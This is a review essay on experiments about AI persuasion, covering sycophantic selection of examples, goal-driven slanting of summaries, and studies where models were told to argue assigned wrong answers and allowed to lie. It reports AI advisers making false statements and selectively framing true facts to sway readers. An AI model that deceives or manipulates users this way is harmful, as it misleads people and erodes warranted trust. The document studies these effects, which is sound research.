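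Suppose an AI lists eight true but suspicious facts about an event, each 1.2 times as likely if a conspiracy theory about the event is true as if it is false. A reader who starts out 50% confident in the theory and treats the facts as independent and typical of the evidence will multiply the ratios to get 1.2⁸ ≈ 4.3, and become 81% confident. But if any major event has at least eight suspicious facts for an AI to find, the AI could have produced such a list whether or not the theory was true. The list then has a likelihood ratio of about 1, and a reader who knew how the AI had chosen the facts should stay at 50%.

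In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) prove that even a perfect Bayesian reasoner grows more confident without getting closer to the truth if an AI picks examples to fit the reasoner's current hypothesis and the reasoner takes them for a fair sample.

In one experiment, 557 people tried to work out the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6, which was that all three were even. Over three rounds, participants guessed the rule and an AI showed them more sequences. In one condition, the sequences obeyed the real rule but also fitted the person's guess, so someone who guessed "increases by 2" might see 8, 10, 12. Only 8.4% of these people found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random even numbers. With GPT-5.1's default behaviour, 5.9% found it. The first two groups both saw only true examples, but differed in how the AI chose them.

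Language models can also slant a fixed set of facts. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) gave 12 model set-ups three favourable and three unfavourable facts about each of 160 hypothetical decisions, such as whether to buy a financial product. For each decision, the models wrote a neutral summary and one on behalf of an organisation with a goal, such as increasing sales.

The goal mainly affected the order and wording of the facts, and hardly affected which facts the models included. Depending on the model, a favourable fact came before an unfavourable one 4 to 17 percentage points more often, and the wording shifted toward the goal by 0.15 to 0.30 on a scale from −1 to 1. For example, a cost of up to $8,900 became "just $8,900". Giannouris and colleagues analysed only the texts, so their results don't show how much these changes affect readers' beliefs. An AI that argues for a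 conspiracy theory also has more freedom, because nobody gives it the unfavourable facts to summarise.

Misleading content can matter even if it persuades each person less than a lie would. MIT Sloan (2024) describes a study of Facebook posts about COVID-19 vaccines, in which misleading posts that fact-checkers had not flagged were less persuasive than flagged misinformation. The unflagged posts still caused more vaccine scepticism overall because many more people saw them.

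### Why accurate conversations still raised belief

Costello and colleagues also divided the conversations in which the AI promoted a theory into quarters by average accuracy. In the most accurate quarter, belief still rose by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in the three experiments. (The January version, which scored a broader set of claims, gives 13.4, 9.7 and 8.2.) These figures are close to the averages for all such conversations, so the AI did not need many false claims to persuade people.

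Selective use of true claims is one likely explanation, but a conversation can also have a high average score and still contain one important lie. If eleven claims score 95 and one scores 10, the average is about 88. If the low-scoring claim describes a leaked order to spray chemicals, it could account for most of the persuasion.

The researchers also did not assign accuracy at random within each experiment. The most accurate conversations may have been about theories with more real evidence behind them, which would be easier to defend. The comparison therefore can't show how much less persuasive a particular conversation would have been if the AI had replaced its false claims with true ones.

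### Claim accuracy and argument quality

Between the second and third experiments, the accuracy of the claims for the conspiracy theories rose from 67.5 to 85.6, while belief change fell from 11.9 points to 4.6. This is plausibly because the accuracy instruction removed the invented claims that had best supported the theories, which weakened the case for them. If accuracy were the measure of argument quality, the drop of about 0.4 points of belief change per point of accuracy would imply that people found worse arguments more persuasive, which is less plausible.

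Accuracy is a property of each claim on its own, while argument quality depends on how the claims bear on the conclusion. The following claims could all appear in an argument that airliners are secretly spraying chemicals:

| Claim | Accurate? | Support for the theory if the reader believes the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Some aircraft trails last for hours | Yes | Almost none, since ordinary ice trails can too |
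| The US Army secretly released chemicals over cities in the Cold War | Yes | A little |
| A leaked order tells airline pilots to spray chemicals | No | Strong |

The first claim scores higher on accuracy than the third, but a reader who can't check any of the claims should be moved most by the third.

Accuracy still matters to quality. Once someone learns that the order is fake, it gives them no reason to believe the theory. An experiment could separate accuracy from other aspects of quality by having graders score each argument twice, first assuming its claims are true and then after reading a fact-check. If belief change followed the first score but not the second, participants would be weighing the reasons given but failing to detect false premises. If it followed neither score, that would be much better evidence that they were accepting the AI's conclusions uncritically.

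## Right and wrong AI advice on questions with known answers

Suppose a sourdough starter doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10. The jar was half full on day 9, one doubling earlier. Any argument that it was half full on day 5 must contain a false premise or an invalid step, because valid reasoning from true premises can't lead to a false conclusion. On questions like this, researchers know that the argument for the wrong answer is unsound without having to grade it.

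An AI can give a bad argument for a right answer or a reasonable argument for a wrong one. But on questions with known answers, whether the answer is right is usually a better indicator of argument quality than it is in politics.

### Four experiments with an assigned answer

Jones and colleagues used 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers. One question was whether a helium balloon moves forwards or backwards when the car it is in accelerates. Participants answered all the questions, rated their confidence, discussed five of them with an adviser and then answered those five again. The adviser was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments, and either GPT-5 or another participant in the fourth.

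The researchers told the AI adviser which answer to argue for, instructed it to be as persuasive as possible, and allowed it to lie. Participants knew only that the adviser might not always be correct. The adviser built a track record over the first four questions, and the fifth tested how much influence it had. Below, "success" means that a participant who had disagreed with the adviser switched to its answer.

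Arguing for a wrong answer made the AI's arguments worse. Another model later classified the transcripts and found that the AI made false statements in 94% of the conversations in which it argued for a wrong answer and in 7% of those in which it argued for a right one. The AI also used mathematics and general principles more often when it argued for a right answer.

### Why the truth advantage depends on confidence

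An adviser that is always right may persuade people through its track record, which can distort the truth advantage. Jones and colleagues therefore pooled the 677 AI conversations in which the adviser had no track record yet or had one unrelated to whether its current answer was right.

| Conversation | Average initial confidence | Success, AI right | Success, AI wrong | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
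| First | 90% | 82% | 60% | 22 points |
| Final | 47% | 81% | 78% | 3 points |

The advantage was statistically significant in first conversations (p = .002) but not in final ones (p = .33). Participants' confidence probably explains most of the difference, because in two of the experiments the final question was one they felt unsure about.

Confidence made people harder to persuade mainly when they had started with the right answer. In that group, the AI's predicted success rate fell from 82% at 50% confidence to 60% at 90% confidence. Among people who had started with the wrong answer, it fell only from 83% to 77%. People who are confident and right often know something that exposes the flaw in the AI's argument, which is a more likely explanation than stubbornness, since stubbornness should have reduced the AI's success about equally in both groups.

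People who are unsure have less knowledge to check an argument against. This fits the conspiracy experiments, in which Costello and colleagues found no consistent truth advantage among people who began near the middle of the scale. Liu and colleagues found a much larger gap between right and wrong answers in their quiz experiment, but they included people who already agreed with the persuader.

GPT-4.5 abandoned its position in 54% of the conversations in which it had to defend day 5 for the sourdough question. Such concessions were rare in the pooled data (12 of 677 conversations), but excluding them raises the success rate for wrong answers from 71% to 73%, and the overall truth advantage then falls just short of significance (p = .053). The link between confidence and the truth advantage becomes slightly stronger. Excluding these conversations may also hide part of the truth advantage,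 because the AI may have conceded when a participant found the flaw.

The right answer is usually the one the model would give if it hadn't been told what to argue. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models were more persuasive when they defended positions that matched their prior beliefs, although their arguments against those beliefs tended to rate higher in quality in pairwise comparisons. Correct advice could therefore be more persuasive partly because the model already leans toward it, and this advantage might shrink on questions that models tend to get wrong.

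### Conversations compared with bare hints

The third experiment, with 420 students, included a *bare-assertion condition*, in which the AI states its conclusion without an argument. Students in this condition saw a one-line hint naming the supposedly correct answer instead of having a conversation. The figures below cover only the first four questions and only students who never learned the correct answers.

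| Format | Success, AI right | Success, AI wrong | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 81% | 48% | 33 points |
| Hint | 25% | 32% | −7 points |

The truth advantage probably came from the content of the conversations, rather than from students holding on to right answers more firmly than wrong ones whatever the AI said. When a hint merely contradicted them, students gave up right answers at least as readily as wrong ones. Compared with a hint, a conversation raised the AI's success by 56 points when it was right and by 16 when it was wrong.

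This is good evidence that people responded to more than the AI's verdict. But besides reasons, a conversation adds things that a hint lacks, such as rapport, length and the chance to ask questions. Flattery, for instance, was associated with more success even when the researchers looked only at the AI's opening message. A condition in which students read one written argument and couldn't reply would help separate these influences.

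The students' experience of the adviser could also have contributed, because each student's adviser was either always right or always wrong on these four questions. The truth advantage in these conversations was only 6 points on the first question (65% against 59%) and grew later. However, the adviser's record had no clear effect on the fifth question when students received no feedback, so it probably doesn't explain the whole pattern.

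Unsound arguments were still more persuasive than no argument. On the fifth question, the AI always argued for a wrong answer to a student who had been confident in the right one. It persuaded the student in 42% of conversations, compared with 17% of hints, which gave no argument. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that written explanations similarly increased agreement with a model's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. An explanation can therefore make people more likely to accept a wrong answer, even if a sound explanation would have persuaded them more.

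### What people learned from feedback

In some conditions, participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could work out how reliable the AI adviser was. The table shows success on the fifth question when the AI had been right on all four earlier questions and when it had been wrong on all four.

| Fifth question | Format | Feedback | Earlier advice all right | Earlier advice all wrong |
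|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant unsure | Conversation | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Participant unsure | Conversation | No | 90% | 89% |
| Participant confidently right | Conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Participant confidently right | Conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| Participant confidently right | Hint | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| Participant confidently right | Hint | No | 19% | 16% |

When participants were confidently right, the AI's fifth answer was always wrong, regardless of its record. With feedback, an AI with a perfect record persuaded two-thirds of these participants to abandon a correct answer they had held with about 95% confidence, while an AI that had always been wrong persuaded only 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .35).

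The consistently wrong AI's 61% success rate among unsure people is less striking because the researchers calculated that people this unsure would switch answers about 40% of the time by chance. They calculated a chance rate of about 3% for the confident participants.

Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in AI and lose it rather than gain it. In the fourth experiment, the AI succeeded 83% of the time on the first question, before it had any record. On the last question, an AI with a perfect record succeeded 90% of the time, which was not a significant increase. But the third experiment suggests that people can gain trust. Feedback raised the success rate of the AI with a perfect record from 38% to 67%, with about 50 people in each group. Such an increase may be easier to detect when people begin with confident opinions, because the AI's success rate then starts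 lower and has more room to rise.

The effect of feedback is mainly evidence about *deference*, accepting a conclusion because of who or what states it. Participants could learn whether the AI was usually right without examining its arguments. Feedback also made people distinguish between reliable and unreliable hints, which contained no reasons to evaluate. On the main measure, the effect of the AI's record did not differ significantly between hints and conversations (p = .57).

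Without feedback, people seem to have rejected some bad arguments without losing trust in the AI that made them. In the second experiment, a consistently wrong AI persuaded participants in 53% of the early conversations in which it disagreed with them, against 83% for a consistently right one. Participants also thought the wrong AI had made incorrect statements more often (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale). Yet on the fifth question, which they knew less about, they followed both AIs equally.

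### Human persuaders

In the fourth experiment, the researchers recruited 386 adults online and had some of them act as advisers. They assigned the human advisers' answers in the same way as the AI's, so about half the time the advisers had to argue against their own choice. Everyone who received advice also received feedback.

| Adviser on the final question | Success, adviser right | Success, adviser wrong | Truth advantage |
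|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 65% | 33% | 32 points |
| AI | 78% | 63% | 15 points |

The truth advantage was significant for human advisers (p = .001) and just short of significant for AI advisers (p = .06). The difference between the two advantages was not significant (p = .27), so the experiment does not establish whether the truth helps human advisers more than AI advisers.

Human advisers also gave bad arguments for right answers. They made false statements in 35% of the conversations in which they argued for the truth, compared with about 5% for the AI. One claimed that Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall. Their messages were also shorter, with a median of 56 characters compared with the AI's 237. A perfect record hardly helped them. Human advisers who had been right on every earlier question succeeded 51% of the time on the final one, compared with 45% for those who had been right on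 half. For AI, the figures were 90% and 55%. This difference may arise partly because people discount a good record when the adviser's explanations are poor.

The human truth advantage came mostly from advisers arguing against their own original answer. They succeeded 74% of the time when the answer they had to defend was right and 26% when it was wrong. Advisers defending their own original answer succeeded 56% of the time when it was right and 43% when it was wrong. Jones and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to argue convincingly for something they believe is false.

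Easy questions could also contribute to this pattern. When both people had originally chosen the right answer and the adviser had to argue against it, the question was probably easier than average and its wrong answer harder to defend. The researchers' regression accounted for some questions being easier to argue about than others, but not for the truth advantage being larger on some questions than on others.

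### An optional assistant that is sometimes wrong

Jones and colleagues gave every participant an adviser, but Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, let people choose whether to consult one. Their pooled analysis covers 1,372 participants and 9,593 answers from three experiments. The questions came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each problem has a tempting wrong answer. In a problem of this type, a mug and a spoon cost $2.20 together, and the mug costs $2 more than the spoon. Many people first think the spoon costs 20 cents, but it costs 10.

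Participants could open a chat with GPT-4o on each question. Hidden instructions made the model give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation. In the first experiment, people without the assistant answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. People with access answered 71.0% correctly when it was set to be right, about 25 points higher, and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, about 14 points lower. Access also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half the assistant's answers were wrong.

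Shaw and Nave call this pattern *cognitive surrender*, which means adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny instead of using one's own intuition or reasoning. The accuracy figures show that the AI had a large influence, but not how closely people scrutinized its answers. Someone who read every explanation carefully and was sometimes fooled would also do better with right advice than with wrong advice.

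It is more informative to compare how often people followed right and wrong answers after they had chosen to consult the assistant.

| Experiment and condition | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Standard | 92.7% | 79.8% | 12.9 points |
| 2. No time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 5.7 points |
| 2. 30 seconds per question | 67.4% | 72.3% | −4.9 points |
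| 3. No incentives or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 points |
| 3. Incentives and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 points |

The rates for wrong answers overstate how often the AI misled people, because many would have chosen the tempting answer without it. The accuracy figures from the first experiment give a rough correction. Participants consulted the assistant on 54.4% of the questions when it was right and 52.8% when it was wrong. If the assistant affected accuracy only when people consulted it, its effect on those questions was:

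> right advice: (71.0 − 45.8) / 0.544 = a rise of 46 points
>
> wrong advice: (45.8 − 31.5) / 0.528 = a fall of 27 points

If people would have answered 46% of these questions correctly by themselves, about the same as the group without the assistant, then right advice corrected about 85% of the mistakes they would have made (46 of 54), and wrong advice made about 59% of their would-be right answers wrong (27 of 46). By this estimate, right advice was noticeably more effective than wrong advice, and the difference is larger than the raw rates of 92.7% and 79.8% suggest.

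### Time pressure, money and feedback

The second experiment gave some participants 30 seconds per question. Accuracy without the assistant fell from 46.9% to 32.6%. Among people who consulted the assistant, the gap between how often they followed right and wrong answers disappeared, as the elaboration likelihood model would predict for people with less time to think. But the change in the gap was not significant (p = .10), so this is only weak support for the model.

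The result was much clearer in the third experiment, where some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the assistant's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and accepted slightly more of the right ones. They must have checked at least some of the answers. General distrust of the AI would have made them accept fewer right answers too, and they couldn't use feedback on earlier questions to predict which answers would be wrong, because the assistant was right or wrong at random.

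They may have done this by solving the problem themselves rather than by evaluating the explanation. Incentives and feedback raised accuracy on the question without an assistant from 42.4% to 64.2%, so people could solve more of the problems when they tried harder. They could therefore have rejected more wrong answers without judging the AI's reasoning any better.

The same experiment shows why the gap in accuracy is a poor measure of surrender. Accuracy was 37.8 points higher with right advice than with wrong advice in the control group, and 35.5 points higher with incentives and feedback. The gap hardly changed, even though people with incentives and feedback were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They would also have got more questions right on their own, so each wrong answer they accepted was more likely to replace a right one.

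Shaw and Nave combined incentives with feedback, so their experiment can't separate their effects. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested incentives without feedback in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. They asked participants about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, because the AI they used almost always got these wrong. Participants could decline to answer. In three of the five experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

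In the last of these, with 853 participants, the advice appeared automatically. Among people who saw it, incentives raised accuracy from 7% to 14%, still below the 27% among people without AI. Since participants couldn't avoid the advice, they probably improved by rejecting it more often. With incentives, they also declined to answer 7% of the time instead of 1%, though people without AI did so at least 35% of the time.

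Incentives alone can therefore reduce reliance on wrong advice, though modestly at these stakes. The experiments can't show whether incentives also make people better at telling good advice from bad, because the advice was almost never good. Marcoccia and colleagues also told the AI to answer briefly, so participants had little reasoning to judge.

In the pooled data from Shaw and Nave, accuracy depended less on whether the AI was right among people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call *need for cognition*, and among people who scored higher on a short intelligence test. People who trusted AI more depended on it more. Jones and colleagues found that people with a higher need for cognition were harder to persuade, while self-rated expertise in the subject made no clear difference. These results fit the idea that some people accept AI advice because they don't think hard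 about it, but the researchers measured these traits rather than assigning them, so other differences between people could explain the results.

### Correct answers and convincing arguments

Both studies varied whether the AI's answer was correct, but neither measured how strong participants found its arguments. Shaw and Nave attached a short explanation to both right and wrong answers. Jones and colleagues told the AI to argue as persuasively as possible for either side. The arguments for wrong answers were unsound, but participants who couldn't spot the error might reasonably have found them as strong as the arguments for right answers.

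Four arguments about the mug and spoon show the difference between correctness and apparent quality.

| Answer | Argument that looks careful | Argument that looks poor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cents (right) | At 10 cents for the spoon, the mug costs $2.10, and together they cost $2.20. | Spoons are small, so this one costs 10 cents. |
| 20 cents (wrong) | The mug accounts for $2 of the $2.20, which leaves 20 cents for the spoon. | Spoons are shiny, so this one costs 20 cents. |

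Comparing right and wrong answers within a column gives the truth advantage, while comparing the careful and poor arguments for the same answer gives something much closer to a quality slope. Someone who accepted both careful arguments and rejected both poor ones would show no truth advantage but would be highly sensitive to how well an argument seems to support its conclusion. They would accept the careful argument for the wrong answer because they missed that $2 is the difference between the two prices, not the price of the mug.

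The experiments by Jones and colleagues and by Shaw and Nave did not deliberately include arguments like those in the right-hand column. Belief change could therefore depend strongly on argument quality even if correct advice persuaded people only slightly more than wrong advice in their results. The bare hints only partly substitute for such arguments, because they show how people respond when the AI gives no reason, and people might respond quite differently to a bad reason.

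## What a flat slope shows about uncritical acceptance

A flat slope seems to show that people accept an AI's reasoning uncritically. Written out in steps, the inference is:

1. The strong and weak arguments differed in quality.
2. Participants could have detected the difference.
3. The arguments were alike in everything else that affects belief.
4. Belief change was the same after both.
5. So participants did not evaluate the arguments.

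A flat slope establishes only step 4, and only if the estimate is precise enough to pass an equivalence test. Steps 1 to 3 need separate evidence. Concluding that people accepted the arguments uncritically also requires the unstated assumption that anyone who evaluated them would have changed their belief more after strong arguments than after weak ones. But someone can see that an argument is weak and still believe its conclusion because they trust whoever gave it.

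A flat slope is evidence of uncritical acceptance, and a likelihood ratio measures how strong that evidence is. Suppose a study would find a flat slope 90% of the time if participants were uncritical. If they weren't, it would still find one 30% of the time, because one of the other steps might fail. The likelihood ratio is then 3, so someone who thought uncritical acceptance was 40% likely should raise that to 67% after seeing a flat slope. If a better design cuts the 30% to 5%, the ratio is 18 and the same person should go from 40% to 92%.

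### Testing the premises

The simplest alternative explanation for a flat slope is that the arguments differed too little in quality, since a model asked for a weak argument may write a fairly good one. Independent graders can check for this, but a better check is to find a group of readers who respond to the difference. In 1981, students who expected a proposed exam to affect them responded very differently to Petty and colleagues' strong and weak arguments, so too small a difference in quality can't explain why the other students hardly distinguished between them. An AI experiment could create such a group by giving some participants plenty of time and paying them for accurate judgments.

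Participants may also lack the knowledge to spot the flaw. In the earlier drug-trial example, they may not know that doctors sometimes give new drugs to their healthier patients. Researchers could give half the participants a short note explaining this, whether they read the strong or the weak version. If the slope is 0 without the note and 10 points with it, participants were probably willing to weigh the reasons but didn't know this fact.

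People can also fail to use knowledge they have. When Shaw and Nave paid participants for right answers and gave them feedback, those participants rejected about twice as many of the assistant's wrong answers as the control group did. Lack of knowledge therefore can't fully explain why people in the control group followed wrong answers.

Confounds that offset an effect of argument quality are harder to rule out, because researchers may not have thought to match the arguments on them. For instance, differences in novelty may have hidden an effect of quality in the conspiracy experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues.

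| Rival explanation | Extra condition or measure | Result that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Failed manipulation | Blind graders, and a group paid to judge carefully | Neither can tell strong from weak |
| Flaw beyond the audience's knowledge | A note supplying the missing fact | A slope appears among people who read the note |
| Offsetting confound | Strong and weak versions crossed with length or tone | A slope appears when that feature is equal |
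| Deference | A bare-assertion condition | The bare assertion persuades about as well as either argument |

### When taking an AI's word is reasonable

Unlike the other explanations, deference can be the right response to the evidence. Suppose an AI gets two-option questions right 80% of the time, whichever option is correct. If it answers "A", the likelihood ratio of that answer alone is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Someone with no opinion should move from 50% to 80% confidence in A before reading any reasons.

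If the AI adds an argument so weak that its ratio is 1, the person should still end at 80%. A strong, independent argument with a ratio of 4 raises the combined ratio from 4 to 16, which takes them to 94%, so the ideal slope is 14 points. A person who ignored the source would stay at 50% after the weak argument and reach 80% after the strong one, a slope of 30 points. The trusting person's slope is about half as large, even though they give each argument the correct weight.

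With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the weak argument should leave the reader 95% confident and the strong one 98.7% confident. An equivalence test with limits of 5 percentage points could count this 3.7-point difference as a flat slope, even though the reader has responded exactly as they should. Analysing log odds avoids this problem.

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the argument is separate from the AI's grounds for its answer. In *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky explains what happens when it isn't. If a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent each make a surprising claim about rocks, it makes sense to believe the geologist. But if both then present equally good technical cases, and the references check out, the geologist keeps at most a small advantage. Experts' opinions are evidence because experts have seen the arguments, so someone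 who fully understands the arguments has little left to learn from the opinions:

> P(true | argument and expert opinion) = P(true | argument)

A reader who can judge the AI's argument, and who thinks the AI has no other reasons for its claim, should therefore stop relying on the AI's word. After a worthless argument, that reader should be back near 50%. Yudkowsky accepts that an expert's authority still matters when the audience can't follow the argument, or when the expert is more likely to know of counterevidence. So readers have the most reason to defer to the AI when they can't judge its argument, which is also when they are least likely to notice a flaw.

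*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), a paper on why people defer to AI, describes the "pre-emption thesis", a view held by some philosophers on which a trusted authority's word replaces a person's own weighing of the evidence instead of adding to it. Someone who followed this rule would have a slope of exactly zero, but they would have a reason to defer, because the rule applies only when they have grounds to think the authority will reach a more accurate conclusion than they would alone.

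### How trust changes the slope in practice

Hahn and colleagues tested the combination of argument and source on 120 Cardiff University undergraduates. The students rated from 0 to 10 how far they believed that an invented drink called FIZZ would increase their energy, before and after reading a message about it. The strong message cited scientific tests, the weak one quoted athletes, and the very weak one praised the drink's bubbles and its name. The message came from either an independent consumer watchdog or a circular email. The reported tests imply these differences in belief change:

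| Source | Strong minus weak | Weak minus very weak | Strong minus very weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer watchdog | −0.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Circular email | 1.9 | 0.6 | 2.5 |

With 20 students in each condition, every figure has a margin of error of about 1 point. When the messages came from the watchdog, the scientific tests persuaded students no better than the athletes did. An experimenter who ran only those two conditions might have concluded that students couldn't tell the messages apart, but students who got them by email clearly could. Trust in the watchdog also had limits, since its very weak message persuaded students less than its weak one.

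In another experiment by Hahn and colleagues, the slope was steeper when the source was more trusted. Sixth-form students judged how convinced a fictional character should be by claims such as that a drug was safe because experiments had found no side effects. Whether there had been one experiment or fifty made more difference when the character had read about them in the journal *Science* than in a circular email.

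This makes sense because readers often depend on the source for the facts as well as the verdict. Suppose an AI reports real evidence 60% of the time and otherwise makes up a finding, which supports the claim half the time whether or not it is true. Evidence that would appear 80% of the time if the claim were true and 20% if it were false has a ratio of 4. The AI's report of it has a ratio of only:

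> (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.68 / 0.32 = 2.1

Even a report of conclusive evidence would have a ratio of only 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Someone who thinks the AI makes everything up should ignore strong and weak evidence alike, which also produces a flat slope. This case is easy to recognise because total persuasion is also close to zero.

Trust can therefore flatten the slope, by making the verdict persuasive on its own, or steepen it, by making the reported facts believable. People expect the source to matter. In *Comparing predictions from the Elaboration Likelihood Model and a Bayesian model*, participants' judgments of a character's belief changed by 44 points out of 100 when the speaker was honest and expert instead of deceptive and inexpert, and by 13 points when the argument was strong instead of weak.

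Deference should also weaken if the argument is bad enough. *The bi-directional relationship between source characteristics and message content* reports that people lower their opinion of a source when it makes an unexpected claim, then give its message less weight. A poor argument could have the same effect, and weak arguments apparently did lower the 1981 students' opinion of the speaker. Asking participants after the message how much they trust the AI would help show whether this happens. If weak arguments lower that trust, people have noticed something wrong, even if their belief in the claim hasn't yet changed.

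### When people know the AI had to take a side

An AI's assertion is evidence for a claim only if the AI would be less likely to make it if the claim were false. If a coin toss decides which side the AI argues, it will argue for A half the time whether A is true or false. The likelihood ratio is then 0.5 / 0.5 = 1, so the assertion alone is no evidence for A, however accurate the AI usually is.

Researchers can separate reasonable deference from uncritical acceptance by showing everyone the same arguments but telling only half the participants about the coin toss. If people were deferring for good reason, the bare assertion should have almost no effect on those who were told, and in the earlier example their slope should rise from 14 points to 30. If the bare assertion persuades them just as much as it persuades the others, trust in the AI's judgment can't justify their change in belief.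 The researchers would need to check that participants understood and remembered the coin toss.

Following wrong advice can still be sensible if people have reason to expect it to be right. Marcoccia and colleagues recognise that following AI advice is usually rational, so they chose film questions that their model almost always got wrong. They conclude that sensible delegation can't explain why people followed its advice. But participants never saw the model's name, and leading models that the researchers tried often got five of the six questions right. A regular user of such models therefore had some reason to expect good advice.

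In one experiment, people without AI reported an average confidence of 30 out of 100 in their answers, and people who could consult it reported 76. The higher figure is roughly what we would expect if people thought the AI was right about three-quarters of the time. They were badly mistaken about this AI, but they could still have had a standard for whom to believe.

### Why a weak argument can count against the claim

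People who know that an AI had to argue for a claim may also expect it to give the best argument it can find. A weak argument then suggests that no better one exists. Suppose the AI can find a strong argument for 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. A strong argument then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, and a weak one has a ratio of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. Someone who starts out 50% confident in the claim should drop to 20% after a weak argument, even though nothing in it counts against the claim.

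| What the reader knows | Belief after weak argument | Belief after strong argument | Ideal slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI chose its answer and is right 80% of the time | 80% | 94% | 14 points |
| A coin toss chose the AI's side | 50% | 80% | 30 points |
| A coin toss chose the AI's side, and the AI gave its best argument | 20% | 80% | 60 points |

*Damned by Faint Praise* (Harris, Corner and Hahn, 2009) demonstrated this effect with references for James, a student applying to study mathematics. The researchers asked 95 undergraduates to rate from 0 to 100 whether the university should accept him. Ratings fell when his maths teacher wrote only that he was punctual and tried to look smart, but didn't reliably change when the same words came from a tutor who met James once a term. When the teacher had already praised his mathematical ability, adding the remark about punctuality raised the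 ratings.

The teacher would presumably have mentioned that James was good at maths if he was, so leaving it out was informative. In general, praise is faint when the source is less likely to leave out the important point if the claim is true than if it is false:

> P(no mention | claim true) < P(no mention | claim false)

Harris and colleagues asked participants to estimate these probabilities. Only 4 of the 62 people who saw the weak reference alone gave estimates that didn't fit the condition, and none of the four lowered their rating of James. The contrast between the teacher and the tutor is less secure because it was significant only in a one-tailed test.

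A larger experiment is closer to the case of an AI assigned a side to argue. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, had 723 people judge whether five hidden sticks were longer or shorter than 5 inches on average. A contestant who could see all five sticks showed participants one of them, and participants knew which verdict would earn the contestant a reward. A 6-inch stick from a contestant arguing for "longer" is weak evidence for that verdict, since sticks could be up to 9 inches long.

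Before judging, participants said which stick they thought a contestant would show. Two-thirds expected the strongest one. After seeing weak evidence, this group's belief in the contestant's side averaged 35 out of 100, where 50 was neutral, while the other participants averaged 50. Barnett and colleagues measured these expectations rather than assigning them, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as attention. Still, the difference is good evidence that many people ask what a motivated speaker has left out.

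These results suggest that if participants know an AI is trying to persuade them, careful readers may move away from its position after a weak argument. A flat slope would then be more surprising and better evidence of uncritical acceptance. The bare-assertion condition would also be harder to interpret, because participants may assume that an AI that could give reasons but doesn't has none. Researchers could avoid this problem by telling participants that the format allows only a one-line answer.

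### Why a steep slope can mislead

A steep slope does not prove independent judgment either. Suppose a reader never examines the AI's reasons, but treats the AI as right 90% of the time when it sounds confident and 60% of the time when it sounds hesitant. If the strong arguments are confident and the weak ones hedged, this reader moves from 50% to 90% after a strong argument and to 60% after a weak one, a slope of 30 points. The reader is still deferring to the AI, though that may be sensible if the AI hedges when it is likely to be wrong.

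Polished writing could have a similar effect. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that people may accept an answer because it reads well, without evaluating it. They didn't vary fluency, so this remains a hypothesis. If it is right, people would reject clumsily written weak arguments because of the writing, and an experimenter could mistake this for good judgment.

Swapping the styles, so that the strong arguments sound hesitant and the weak ones confident, would show whether people follow confidence or reasons. A reader who follows confidence would have a negative slope, while one who follows the reasons would still have a positive one. Researchers could also ask people what was wrong with the weak argument. Someone who rejects it and can identify the flaw has probably judged the reasoning, though some people may sense a flaw that they can't describe.

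### Two readings of the field

The psychologist Tom Stafford argues in *Language models are persuasive* (2025) that the experiments are good news for human rationality, because models persuade people the same way other people do, by citing evidence and making arguments. He relies partly on Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that models were most persuasive when instructed to supply information. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier defends a more general version of this view in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), arguing that people are much less gullible than is commonly thought.

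The evidence supports Stafford's reading more strongly for the presence of information than for its quality. He acknowledges that the accuracy of the models' claims was unrelated to how persuasive the models were. He also says participants give models the benefit of the doubt, and expects people to stop trusting models that prove unreliable. Jones and colleagues' experiments support that expectation only when people learn the right answers.

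*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* also provides some evidence that people weren't thinking carefully about the arguments. In one of its experiments, people's attitudes changed more in conditions where they reported learning more (r = 0.85), but their willingness to act, for example by signing a petition, did not (r = −0.16). An instruction to give information about the issue was among the best at changing attitudes but the worst at changing behaviour. The elaboration likelihood model predicts that careful thought about arguments produces attitudes that guide behaviour. The evidence isn't strong, because the correlations compare a small number of conditions and signing a petition depends on more than being convinced.

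Shaw and Nave take the pessimistic view that people often surrender their judgment to AI. They accept that deferring to a statistically superior system can be the best policy, but their assistant was wrong about half the time, so it was not such a system. Even so, in the first experiment, people with access to it averaged about 51% correct across right and wrong advice, compared with 46% for people without it. Using the assistant therefore didn't lower their accuracy overall, although it raised their confidence more than was warranted.

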